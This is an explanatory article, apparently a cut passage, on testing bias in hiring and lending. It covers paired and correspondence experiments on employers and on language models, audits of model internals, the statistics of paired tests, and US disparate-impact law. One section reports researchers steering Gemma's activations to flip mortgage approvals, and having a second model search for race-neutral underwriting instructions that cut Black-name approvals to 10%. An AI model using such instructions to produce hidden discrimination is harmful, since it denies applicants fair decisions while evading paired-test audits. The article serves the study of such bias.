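# Paired-testing experiments and internal-representation audits as tests of bias in AI models

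## What the two kinds of bias test measure

In a paired test for discrimination, a researcher gives a decision-maker two applications that differ only in a signal of race, gender or another protected trait, and compares the decisions. Social scientists developed the method to study human employers, lenders and landlords. When they send fictitious written applications instead of live applicants, they call it a correspondence experiment. Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, which companies have begun to use in hiring and to consider for lending. They can also run a representation audit on a model, which they can't do on a human decision-maker. In this audit, they examine the numbers the model computes while it processes an application, looking for information about the applicant's group or for associations between that group and traits such as competence.

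Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, ran both kinds of test on one task in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They wrote a short prompt that gives a language model the role of a mortgage underwriter and lists an applicant's name, credit score band, income, requested loan, loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and county. The model must reply with A to approve or B to deny. They built 1,500 pairs of these prompts. The two prompts in each pair have the same financial details, but one has a name associated with Black Americans and the other has a name associated with White Americans. They mainly tested Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that anyone can download and inspect.

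The model looked fair on the paired test. It approved 27.27% of the White-name applications and 27.13% of the Black-name ones, and it approved more often at higher credit scores, so it was not answering at random. For the audit, the researchers recorded the numbers in the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, just before the answer, and averaged the difference between the Black-name and White-name versions. That difference was close to zero at the start of the computation and grew to a magnitude of about 1,200 near the end, still only about 1% of the size of the full internal state. But when they added a large multiple of the difference to the state partway through the computation, the model denied nearly all of 32 White-name applications it had approved.

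### The decision gap

What a paired test estimates is the decision gap, the average effect of changing the group signal with all else fixed. Write D(x, g) for the decision on file x when it carries group signal g, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. Over N files,

decision gap = (1/N) × Σ [ D(xᵢ, White name) − D(xᵢ, Black name) ]

Pairs in which both versions get the same answer add nothing to the sum. In the mortgage test, only 22 of the 1,500 pairs got different answers, 12 favouring the White name and 10 favouring the Black name, so the gap is 2/1,500, or 0.13 percentage points. Chance alone would easily produce a gap of that size.

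In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the same calculation to job applications. They gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, attached to real US job postings, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, approved only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, up to 3.01 points.

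The gap measures a causal effect of the name because the tester wrote both files, so differences in income or schooling can't explain it. But the gap is an average, so it can be near zero even when the name changes individual decisions. Twenty-two of the mortgage files got a different answer under a different name, but these effects cancelled out in the average.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

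A decision gap is different from a difference in approval rates between groups of real applicants. Suppose a lender never looks at names and approves everyone with a credit score above 700. Its decision gap is zero, but if 60% of one group's applicants and 40% of another's score above 700, their approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Conversely, a lender that marks down Black applicants could report equal approval rates if its Black applicants happened to be unusually strong.

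US law has a theory of discrimination for each situation. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm based on race, sex or another protected trait. Research on models commonly uses a plainer sense, treating people differently because of the trait. A decision gap is direct evidence of that, but intent is harder to find in a model. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, arises when a neutral-seeming practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court first recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a power company's job criteria disproportionately screened out Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance.

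To win a disparate-impact case, a plaintiff has to identify a particular policy and show that it causes a substantial difference in outcomes. In employment, federal regulations generally set the threshold at a selection rate below 80% of the most selected group's rate. The credit-score lender, at 40/60 or 67%, would fall below that threshold. The defendant can then show that the policy serves a legitimate need, and the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory policy would serve it as well. A name-swapping test cannot provide evidence on any of these points, since both files in a pair have the same credit score.

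The law on disparate impact is changing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer credit, removed the doctrine from its fair-lending rule, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out, and some states keep the doctrine in their own laws. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines for employers.

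### From text to a decision score

To follow a representation audit one needs a rough picture of how a model gets from a mortgage file to a letter. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe what follows in a transformer, the dominant design for language models. Each token's list passes through a stack of layers (48 in Gemma-3-12B), and each layer adds to it twice. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, which is how the position at the end of the prompt comes to reflect the name and income near the top. Then a small network works on each position separately and transforms what has accumulated there. Leaving aside some rescaling, the list after layer ℓ is the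 starting list plus everything the layers have added so far:

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ (attentionₖ + networkₖ), for k = 1 to ℓ

The list of numbers at a given layer and position is an activation. In Gemma-3-12B it has 3,840 entries.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation, entry by entry, with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and sums the products. Each sum is a logit, a score for that token as the next one. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except A and B, so the model approved a loan whenever the logit for A exceeded the logit for B. The margin between the two logits measures how close the decision was. A name could lower this margin without turning an approval into a denial, so they also compared margins and found no significant difference between the groups.

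An activation with 3,840 entries is a point in a space of 3,840 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. If perceived race is a direction, moving an activation one way along the line makes it more like those the model computes for Black-name files, and moving it the other way makes it more like those for White-name files. The mortgage study uses a simple method to find such a line, which is to average each group's activations and subtract one average from the other. An activation's position along the line is then calculated by multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of the direction and adding the products. In two dimensions, with a direction of (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (10, 5) scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, and one of (5, 10) scores 11. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts lie along straight lines as an approximation that works in some settings.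 Researchers have also found concepts that follow curves or spread over several interacting parts of the space.

The same arithmetic shows how a model can carry group information that leaves its decision alone. Write w_A and w_B for the stored lists of the two answer letters. Apart from a last rescaling,

margin = (w_A − w_B) · h_final

If changing the name shifts the final activation by δ, the margin between A and B changes by (w_A − w_B) · δ. This change is zero when δ is orthogonal to w_A − w_B, however large δ is. The effect of a shift in a middle layer is harder to judge, because later layers can cancel the shift or turn it into one that affects the answer.

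### Encoded, used, or usable

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a model encodes group information, whether it uses that information in a particular decision, and whether it could use that information under other conditions.

When a prompt contains a person's name, the model's activations are almost certain to encode information about race that the name carries. As *Before the Choice* (2026) notes, the input determines every later activation of a deterministic model, so the question of interest is how the model organises the information. If a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can predict race, this shows only that the information is present. *Before the Choice* cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately predicted properties that the model did not need for its task.

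A model may also encode a link between a group and a judgement, which is closer to what people mean by bias than merely registering that a name is typical of one group. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) built a direction for expertise by contrasting sentences from self-described experts with those from self-described beginners, then measured how far a user's stated race, gender or income moved the activation along it. A shift would mean that the model associates the group with being more or less capable.

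A paired test measures whether a model uses a signal in its decisions. A reliable gap in decisions shows that the signal changed them. A gap of zero shows that the signal had no average effect on those files under that prompt.

To test how a model behaves under other conditions, an experimenter can alter its activations directly (called steering), reword its instructions, or train it further. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model search for underwriting instructions that would create a racial gap in approval rates without mentioning race. The best result from one search produced approval rates of 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names, while the weakest of the four searches produced a gap of only 19.6% to 17.8%. So the model that passed the paired test could discriminate heavily under different instructions. How much that should worry a lender depends on how likely such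 instructions are to be used, deliberately or by accident.

### Four possible results

Each test can come back clean or flagged, which gives four combinations, and none of them explains itself.

| Paired test | Representation audit | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | The model ignores the trait, or both tests missed its influence |
| Clean | Flagged | The model holds a bias in check, or the information is harmless |
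| Flagged | Flagged | The internal association drives the decisions, or the two merely coincide |
| Flagged | Clean | The audit examined the wrong part of the model or the wrong concept |

In the mortgage study, the decisions showed no bias but the internal audit flagged it. Fuentes and Mueller report a similar result for hiring. Across 111 résumés and three models, they found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender, although internal signals capable of shifting those rates did differ between groups. Their evidence on race and gender is weaker than their conclusion. For a companion task in which users asked the models professional questions, they describe internal differences by race in the text but call the race and gender differences not significant in a figure caption.

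*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found signs of bias with both tests. Among the 29 models studied, those further trained to follow instructions and human norms selected female candidates 13% more often than identical male ones, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. By the final layer of one of these models, Olmo-3-32B, the further training had increased the internal contribution to hiring for women and Black candidates and decreased it for disabled candidates. The match in direction between the two results is suggestive, but the profiles stated each candidate's group outright, and a model may respond differently to a label than to a name.

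The oddest combination is a paired test that finds bias and an internal audit that finds none. If a deterministic model's answer changes when only the name changes, something inside it must have changed too, so the audit must have missed it, which is easy to do. Tripathy and Buckmann also searched Gemma with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into thousands of candidate features, and found no feature for race in the same model whose decisions they could flip by steering. The nearest published case involves word association rather than applicants. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B linked "black" with guilt, weapons and other negative things in 91.4% of prompts, compared with 64.1% for the version without that training. The instruction-trained version of the smaller 8B model represented "black" and "white" in such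 prompts more as colours than as races. An auditor looking for a strong race signal would have found a weaker one in the kind of model that gave the more biased answers.

Any two names produce some internal difference, so when both tests find no bias, that result depends on how large a difference the auditor counts as bias. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore also paired White names with White names and Black names with Black names. These pairs produced much smaller internal differences than the White-Black pairs, which gives a baseline for judging the difference between the groups.

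Researchers disagree about which evidence deserves the most weight. Gao and colleagues consider large paired audits essential to regulatory compliance. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared association scores with bias in practical tasks across 19 models, and they warn against using the scores as a substitute for measuring bias in those tasks. Tripathy and Buckmann, like Fuentes and Mueller, want auditors to test outputs and internals together. Supporters of disparate-impact law look at outcomes among real people, because a rule that is neutral on its face can still perpetuate past discrimination. Critics of the law reply that a decision-maker may not have helped create the conditions that caused the disparity.

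## How a correspondence experiment is designed and scored

In the 1950s, scholars and community groups in the United States began sending matched pairs of testers to housing agents, as Oh and Yinger (2015) recount in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* The method spread after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Before those laws, many employers and landlords discriminated openly. Gaddis (2018) argues in *Audit Studies* that discrimination became more covert once the law forbade it, and that researchers needed a new way to detect it.

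In a live housing test, a manager picks an advertised home at random and assigns it to two testers, one White and one from a minority group. The testers get similar invented incomes and households that qualify them for the home. They contact the agent separately, follow the same script and ask about other units. Each then records what the agent said and showed, without talking to the other tester. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored four national studies of this kind between 1977 and 2012, and researchers ran similar tests of hiring by sending trained candidates to job interviews.

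Live testers have two drawbacks besides their cost. Two people matched on height, dress and manner still differ in other ways, and most testers know what the study is about. In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark recalls that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticized one prominent set of job audits because the trainers had told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". Testers who expect bad treatment may behave in ways that bring it about. The managers of the national housing studies had reasons to explain the purpose anyway. Testers would have guessed it from their racially mixed training group, and some needed preparing for what they would meet. In 1989, for example, one Black tester got out of a car and saw the agent jump into another car and drive off.

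A correspondence experiment uses written applications instead of live testers, so the employer sees only what the researcher has written and nobody's behaviour in an interview can affect the result. British researchers had tried this by 1970, comparing immigrant with White British applicants. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, count more than 80 field experiments on discrimination in 23 countries since 2000, some with live testers and some on paper. Written applications measure a narrower outcome than live tests, because a fictitious applicant can be invited to an interview but can never receive a job offer or a wage.

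### Building the applications

Two American experiments illustrate the choices involved. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters applied through large companies' hiring websites, starting in 2019.

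Bertrand and Mullainathan were studying a labour market, so they answered more than 1,300 advertisements in the Sunday papers for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs, skipping any that asked applicants to call or visit. Kline and colleagues wanted to compare companies, so they started from the Fortune 500 and kept 108 employers that regularly posted entry-level jobs in many places. They sampled up to 125 vacancies per employer, each in a different county, so that no single manager or town would dominate a company's result.

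Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from two job sites and removed the names. They gave Boston résumés Chicago schools and employers, and Chicago résumés Boston ones, so that nobody would recognise the originals. They sorted the résumés into a better and a weaker group, and added extras such as volunteering or a certificate to the better ones. Kline and colleagues used software to create each applicant, with a high school near the job and two or three past jobs with nearby employers. If a company required a personality test, the software filled in answers that would pass.

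An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so the résumés in a pair have to differ in their details. Researchers assign the names at random, so the same résumé carries a Black name at one employer and a White name at another, and differences in content even out over many applications. Someone testing a language model can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

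The experiment depends on names that signal race. Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979 for first names that were much more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, 30 people per name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not associate with Black people. Kline and colleagues used first names with more than 90% of bearers in one racial group and added distinctive surnames, for about 500 full names in each combination of race and sex. Among first names of the same race and sex, contact rates varied no more than chance would explain. This suggests that employers were responding mainly to race and sex rather than to particular names, though critics doubt that names signal race alone.

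Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each a Black name. Kline and colleagues sent up to four pairs to each job, with one Black and one White name in every pair, and left a day or two between pairs to avoid suspicion. They also assigned sex and age at random, but did not balance them within pairs.

The outcome has to be a response that a fictitious person can receive. Bertrand and Mullainathan set up voice mailboxes and e-mail addresses and counted invitations to interview. They could not count letters because the postal addresses were invented, but human resource managers told them that employers rarely send interview invitations by post. Kline and colleagues counted any voicemail, e-mail or text message within 30 days.

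### The gaps they found

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 2,435 résumés with White names and 2,435 with Black names. Employers called back 9.65% of those with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. A White name brought 50% more callbacks, about the same increase as eight more years of work experience would bring.

Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1% of White-name applicants and 23.0% of Black-name applicants. Holding other résumé features constant, they estimate the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. Much of the drop from 50% in the earlier experiment to 9% in this one occurred because employers in the later experiment contacted far more applicants of both races, which made the denominator larger. The two gaps are fairly close in percentage points. The experiments also covered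 different employers, so the difference between their results is a poor measure of change over time.

An average gap of 2 points could mean that every company discriminates a little or that a few discriminate a lot. The raw gaps of the 108 companies differ more than the true gaps do, because each company received at most about 1,000 applications and its gap contains sampling noise. Kline and colleagues therefore subtracted the variance that noise would produce from the variance of the raw gaps. This left a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. They estimate that the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts Black applicants lost, and the fifth with the smallest gaps for less than 5%. Car dealers and car-service companies had larger gaps, about 4 points on average. The gaps varied little with the outside software that ran the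 hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms caused the differences.

Identifying which companies discriminate is harder. If none of the 108 did, about five would still fail a test at the 5% level by chance, but 31 failed. Kline and colleagues estimate that at most 39% of the companies had no gap. If 5% of those failed by chance, about two of the 31 are probably false alarms. With a stricter cut-off, chosen to keep the expected share of false alarms below 5%, they flagged 23 companies. They withheld the names at first, but two years later *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) graded 97 of the employers and named them.

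### Scoring the pairs

The decision gap is the average of dᵢ, the White-name decision minus the Black-name decision in pair i. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White name succeeds and c the number in which only the Black name does. With N pairs,

gap = (b − c) / N

standard error = √[ Σ (dᵢ − gap)² / (N(N − 1)) ] ≈ √[ b + c − (b − c)²/N ] / N

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true gap that sampling alone would cause. An invented test with 1,000 pairs shows the arithmetic:

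| | Black name accepted | Black name rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name accepted | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| White name rejected | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rates are 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The standard error is √(80 − 0.4)/1,000, or 0.89 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, which is modest evidence of a gap in favour of White names.

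Now suppose an analyst has only the two totals, 250 and 230 acceptances, and treats them as results from unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants. The gap is still 2 points, but the standard error becomes

√(0.25 × 0.75/1,000 + 0.23 × 0.77/1,000) = 1.91 points

and the interval stretches from −1.7 to 5.7. The evidence of a gap has disappeared, although no decision has changed.

Pairing helps because most of what decides an application is the same for both versions. An employer who has already filled the job calls neither applicant, and one who is short of staff may call both. When the two decisions tend to move together, their difference varies less than either decision does:

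variance of the difference = variance for White names + variance for Black names − 2 × covariance

In the example, this is 0.1875 + 0.1771 − 2 × 0.1425 = 0.0796. An experiment without pairs would not have the covariance term and would need about 4.6 times as many applications for the same precision.

In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, half of the applications had Black names and half had female names, yet the standard error was 0.17 points for the race gap and 0.30 for the sex gap. The researchers balanced race within every pair of applications, but the number of applications with female names sent to each job ranged from zero to eight. Differences between jobs therefore cancelled out of the race gap but added noise to the sex gap. Estimating the sex gap as precisely as the race gap would take about three times as many applications.

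Some researchers nevertheless send each employer a single application with a randomly chosen name. An employer who never sees two similar applications is less likely to detect the experiment. Oh and Yinger point out that e-mail is cheap, so a larger sample can make up for the lost precision. Of the ten experiments that Neumark and Rich re-examined, all six on jobs sent several applications to each vacancy, while three of the four on housing sent only one enquiry to each landlord.

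### McNemar's test and the regression form

The usual significance test for paired yes-or-no decisions is McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues applied to their fourteen language models. It uses only the split pairs, those in which the two versions get different answers. If the name had no systematic effect, a split pair would be equally likely to favour either name, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic, with a small correction for whole-number counts, is

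χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The invented test gives 19²/80 = 4.51, with a p-value of about 0.03. The 12 and 10 split pairs in the mortgage test of Gemma give a value of 0.05, far below the threshold, and the 953 and 443 for GPT-3.5-turbo give about 186.

A report on a paired test needs to give the gap and its interval as well as the p-value, because McNemar's test does not measure the size of the gap. If 50 pairs split one way and 30 the other, the test statistic is the same whether the experiment had 1,000 pairs or 100,000, but the gap is 2 percentage points with 1,000 pairs and 0.02 with 100,000.

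Economists often write the same analysis as a regression. For version g of pair i,

decisionᵢg = αᵢ + β × Whiteᵢg + errorᵢg

where White is 1 for the White-name version and 0 for the Black-name version. The pair effect αᵢ is a separate constant for each pair, and it absorbs everything the two versions share, such as the employer and the vacancy. With two versions per pair and no other variables, β equals the average within-pair difference, here 2 points, and its ordinary standard error is again 0.89. If an analyst leaves out the pair effects, β stays the same, because every pair has one application of each kind, but the ordinary standard error goes back up to 1.91. The advantage of a regression is that it can also include résumé features that differ within a pair, or estimate whether the gap is larger for some kinds of applicant than for others.

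All of these formulas assume that pairs are independent of one another. Four pairs sent to the same vacancy are not, since the same person may judge all eight applications. Kline and colleagues deal with this by averaging the differences within each job and then using the job as the unit. For a company with J jobs,

standard error = √[ Σ (gap at job j − company gap)² / (J(J − 1)) ]

Gao and colleagues also had four pairs per job posting. They repeated their analysis with whole postings as the unit, and no conclusion changed.

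### Net and gross differences

The gap is a net figure, the share of pairs that favour White names minus the share that favour Black names. Gross figures give each share separately. In the invented test, the gross rates are 5% in favour of White names and 3% in favour of Black names, so the net gap is 2 percentage points. The gap of 9 percentage points in the 2012 national housing study is also net. It is the share of pairs in which agents showed more homes to the White buyer minus the share in which they showed more to the equally qualified Black buyer.

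Bertrand and Mullainathan report both kinds for the advertisements they answered. Employers treated the two groups equally in 88.1% of cases, favoured White applicants in 8.4% and favoured Black applicants in 3.5%. In most cases of equal treatment, no applicant received a callback, which happened for 83.4% of all advertisements. In the 220 cases with at least one callback, employers favoured White applicants about half the time, favoured Black applicants a fifth of the time and treated the groups equally in the rest.

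Gross figures tend to overstate discrimination. An employer with time for one interview has to choose between two similar applicants, and may choose by résumé layout or by who applied first. Some of the 8.4% must be accidents like these, and the 3.5% roughly indicates how many, assuming that nobody deliberately favours Black applicants. A deterministic language model given the same file under both names has no such random variation, so any split pair is an effect of the name.

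Net figures can err in the other direction, by hiding discrimination that cancels out across employers. Kline and colleagues found almost no average difference between men and women, 0.02 points, but the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and some companies favoured men while others favoured women. Another company's preference for women doesn't help a woman who has been turned down unless she also applies there. An experiment with one application per employer can't produce gross figures, because researchers can't see how the same employer would have treated the other applicant.

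### Power and equivalence

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists. It is awkward to calculate for matched yes-or-no decisions, as Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, point out. One difficulty is that it depends on the share of split pairs, which nobody knows before the experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level, when a share s of pairs will split, the approximate number of pairs is

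N ≈ [ 1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − δ²) ]² / δ²

For the invented test, where the gap is 2 points and 8% of pairs split, this comes to about 1,570 pairs. With the same gap, it would be about 780 pairs if 4% split and about 3,100 if 16% split. With only 1,000 pairs, the invented test would have had about a 61% chance of a significant result, even though the gap is real.

A statistically insignificant result from a small sample is weak evidence of fairness. Among women applying for sales jobs, Bertrand and Mullainathan found callback rates of 8.4% for White names and 6.8% for Black names, with about 500 applications in each group. The difference was not significant, but the data fit no gap and the full sample's 3.2-percentage-point gap about equally well, so they don't show that sales employers treated these women equally.

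To show that a gap is small, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin in advance, the largest acceptable gap, and then tests whether the true gap lies within it. In the common version, the 90% confidence interval has to fall entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The invented test has a 90% interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points, so it passes with a margin of 4 points and fails with a margin of 3. With the 4-point margin, the gap is both significantly different from zero and small enough to accept.

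The same calculation applies to the mortgage result. With 22 split pairs out of 1,500, the standard error is 0.31 points and the 90% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6 points. If the researchers had set a margin of 1 point beforehand, the interval would have fallen within it, so it is much better evidence of a small average gap than the lack of significance alone. Kline and colleagues similarly report that their data rule out average gaps by sex of roughly 0.6 points or more.

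Choosing the margin is partly a legal question. Kline and colleagues note that the Civil Rights Act prohibits any discrimination on a protected trait, which leaves no obvious room for a tolerable gap. But no experiment can prove that a gap is exactly zero, so anyone who wants positive evidence of equal treatment has to accept some margin. Individual employers may also treat applicants unequally even when the average gap falls within the margin. The average sex gap would easily pass a margin of 1 point, even though the gap varied across companies by much more than that.

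### Motive

A callback gap shows that the name changed decisions but not why. Economists distinguish two explanations. In taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes hiring members of a group, or expects customers or staff to dislike it. In statistical discrimination, the employer uses group membership to guess at something the application leaves out. For example, an employer with no dislike of Black colleagues might still assume, rightly or wrongly, that an applicant with a Black name has had less training than a White applicant with the same résumé.

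Neumark shows how the two combine, using a simple model in which an employer's treatment of an applicant rises in step with expected productivity. When the written qualifications are the same, those terms cancel, and what remains is

gap = penalty from distaste + (expected unseen productivity of White applicants − expected unseen productivity of Black applicants)

The experiment measures only the sum. Because hiring decisions are yes-or-no, groups can also show a gap if they differ in the spread of their unseen productivity.

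The law often treats statistical discrimination and discrimination from distaste alike. An employer may not act on assumptions about the average member of a race or sex, so both count as disparate treatment, and Kline and colleagues say they measure such treatment "however motivated". The distinction matters more for remedies, because better information about applicants might reduce statistical discrimination but would do little about distaste.

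Researchers investigate the motive by checking where the gap grows or shrinks. If employers were using race to fill in missing information, a fuller and stronger résumé should help Black applicants at least as much as White ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no sign of this. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could easily be chance. Employers may have stopped reading once they saw the name, in which case the extra qualifications could not have corrected any assumption.

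Kline and colleagues found larger race gaps in industries where workers deal with the public, which fits the idea that employers give in to customers' prejudices, real or imagined. They also found smaller gaps at more profitable companies, as the economist Gary Becker's theory of taste-based discrimination predicts. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found no significant differences between industries, but with about 1,300 advertisements they had much less power to detect them. These patterns are weaker evidence than the gap itself, because the researchers could randomly assign names but not industries or profit levels, and companies that differ in those ways also differ in many others.

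## What can make a matched-pair result misleading

Matching two applications removes the differences an employer can see, but the employer still has to guess at what the applications leave out. If employers expect less of Black applicants on average, that is statistical discrimination, and the gap rightly includes it. A harder problem, identified by Heckman and Siegelman in 1993, is that a gap can appear if unseen qualities vary more in one group than in the other, even when an employer applies the same standard to both groups and expects the same of them on average. Heckman therefore warned in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) that such tests can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does. Neumark considers this perhaps the most damaging criticism of the method, and noted almost two decades later that researchers had ignored it.

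### A gap without a double standard

Suppose an employer calls back every applicant whose overall quality exceeds a bar, c. Overall quality is the quality shown on the résumé, x, plus an unseen part that averages zero and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance of a callback is then

P(callback) = 1 − Φ((c − x)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let σ be 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so that B's variance is 2.25 times A's, the ratio Heckman used in his own illustration.

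| Résumé quality | Group A (σ = 1) | Group B (σ = 1.5) | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 15.9% | 25.2% | B favoured by 9 points |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% | No gap |
| One unit above the bar | 84.1% | 74.8% | A favoured by 9 points |

An applicant with a weak résumé gets a callback only if the unseen part is unusually good, and an applicant with a strong résumé misses out only if the unseen part is unusually bad. Both extremes are more common in the more variable group. So a researcher who sent out weak résumés would report discrimination against the less variable group, while one who sent strong résumés to the same employer would report discrimination against the more variable group.

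The same mechanism can hide a real double standard. Suppose the employer sets the bar half a unit higher for group B. With weak résumés, B's callback rate falls to 1 − Φ(1.5/1.5), or 15.9%, the same as A's, so the test shows no gap. With strong résumés, B's rate is 63.1% against 84.1% for A, a gap of 21 points.

Researchers rarely know whether their résumés are above or below the bar, because they don't see the employer's real applicants. They also have reasons to avoid both weak and very strong résumés. Weak résumés get few callbacks, which limits statistical power, while very strong ones may lead employers to think that the applicant is overqualified and will go elsewhere.

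One could object that a gap of this kind isn't false, because the name led the employer to treat the groups differently, based on a belief about how much their members vary. Neumark separates it from other discrimination for two reasons. As far as he knows, legal scholars don't regard decisions based on a group's variance as discriminatory. He also considers the effect an artefact of the experiment, because researchers give all their applicants similar qualifications, whereas real applicants differ widely.

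The example only partly supports his second reason. If half of the real applicants were one unit below the bar and half one unit above it, the advantages would cancel out and employers would call back 50% of each group. If real applicants instead averaged one unit below the bar, with a standard deviation of 1, the callback rates would be Φ(−1/√2) = 24.0% for A and Φ(−1/√3.25) = 29.0% for B, since the variances of the shown and unseen parts add up. The gap would shrink from 9 points to 5, so a difference in variance would also affect real hiring where most applicants fall short.

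### Neumark's correction

When unseen qualities vary more in one group than in the other, a better résumé raises that group's chances by less. Neumark's correction uses this difference to estimate the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations in unseen qualities.

The first step is to convert each callback rate to a z-score, the value of z for which Φ(z) equals that rate. In the employer model above, the z-scores are

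z_A = (βx − c)/σ_A

z_B = (βx − c − γ)/σ_B

where β is the effect of résumé quality on perceived productivity and γ is the extra height of the bar for group B. Both are straight lines in x, with slopes of β/σ_A and β/σ_B. Dividing one slope by the other removes β:

slope_A / slope_B = σ_B / σ_A

Once this ratio is known, the heights of the two lines give γ. In the example with the hidden double standard, group A's rates of 15.9% and 84.1% convert to z-scores of −1 and 1, a slope of 1 per unit of quality. Group B's rates of 15.9% and 63.1% convert to −1 and 0.33, a slope of 0.67. The ratio of the slopes is 1.5, the correct value for this example. Halfway between the two résumés, B's z-score is −0.33, and multiplying by 1.5 gives −0.5, so the bar for B is half a unit higher. A researcher who used only weak résumés could not have detected this higher bar.

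In practice, researchers estimate everything at once with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the unexplained variation differ between groups. The method assumes that employers call back applicants who exceed a threshold, that the unseen qualities follow a bell curve, and that at least one résumé feature affects callbacks and changes perceived productivity equally in both groups.

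The assumption of equal effects is the most doubtful. An employer might discriminate against highly educated Black applicants but not less educated ones, which would flatten the slope for a reason unrelated to variance. Researchers can check for this if the résumés vary in several ways, because each feature should give the same ratio of slopes if the assumption holds. But an employer who only skims résumés with Black names would give less weight to every feature, perhaps in similar proportions. The résumés would then pass the check, and researchers would wrongly attribute the effect of the employer's inattention to a large variance. Neumark acknowledges that passing doesn't prove the assumption. When he simulated one case in which it was false, the method got the size of the discrimination wrong but did not reverse its direction or indicate discrimination where there was none.

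Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, which had been written at two levels of quality. The ordinary analysis gives a gap of about 3 percentage points. In the corrected analysis, employers valuing Black applicants less widens the gap by 5.4 to 8.6 points, and a larger variance narrows it by 2.8 to 6.2 points. The original experiment may therefore have understated discrimination. But the estimated ratios of standard deviations, 1.15 to 1.37, do not differ significantly from 1, so the data are also compatible with no correction being needed.

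### Reanalysing earlier experiments

Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten experiments whose applications varied enough in quality to allow it. Before the correction, all 13 job estimates and all seven housing estimates showed significant discrimination against the group in question. Afterwards, all seven housing estimates remained significant, but only six of the 13 job estimates did, one of them at the 10% level.

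Some of their estimates follow, with standard errors in brackets. A positive gap means the comparison group did better. The last column gives the standard deviation of unseen qualities in the group studied, divided by the standard deviation in the comparison group.

| Group and country | Ordinary gap (points) | Corrected gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish job applicants, Belgium | 8.2 (3.4) | −4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
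| Middle Eastern job applicants, Sweden | 9.5 (0.9) | 10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
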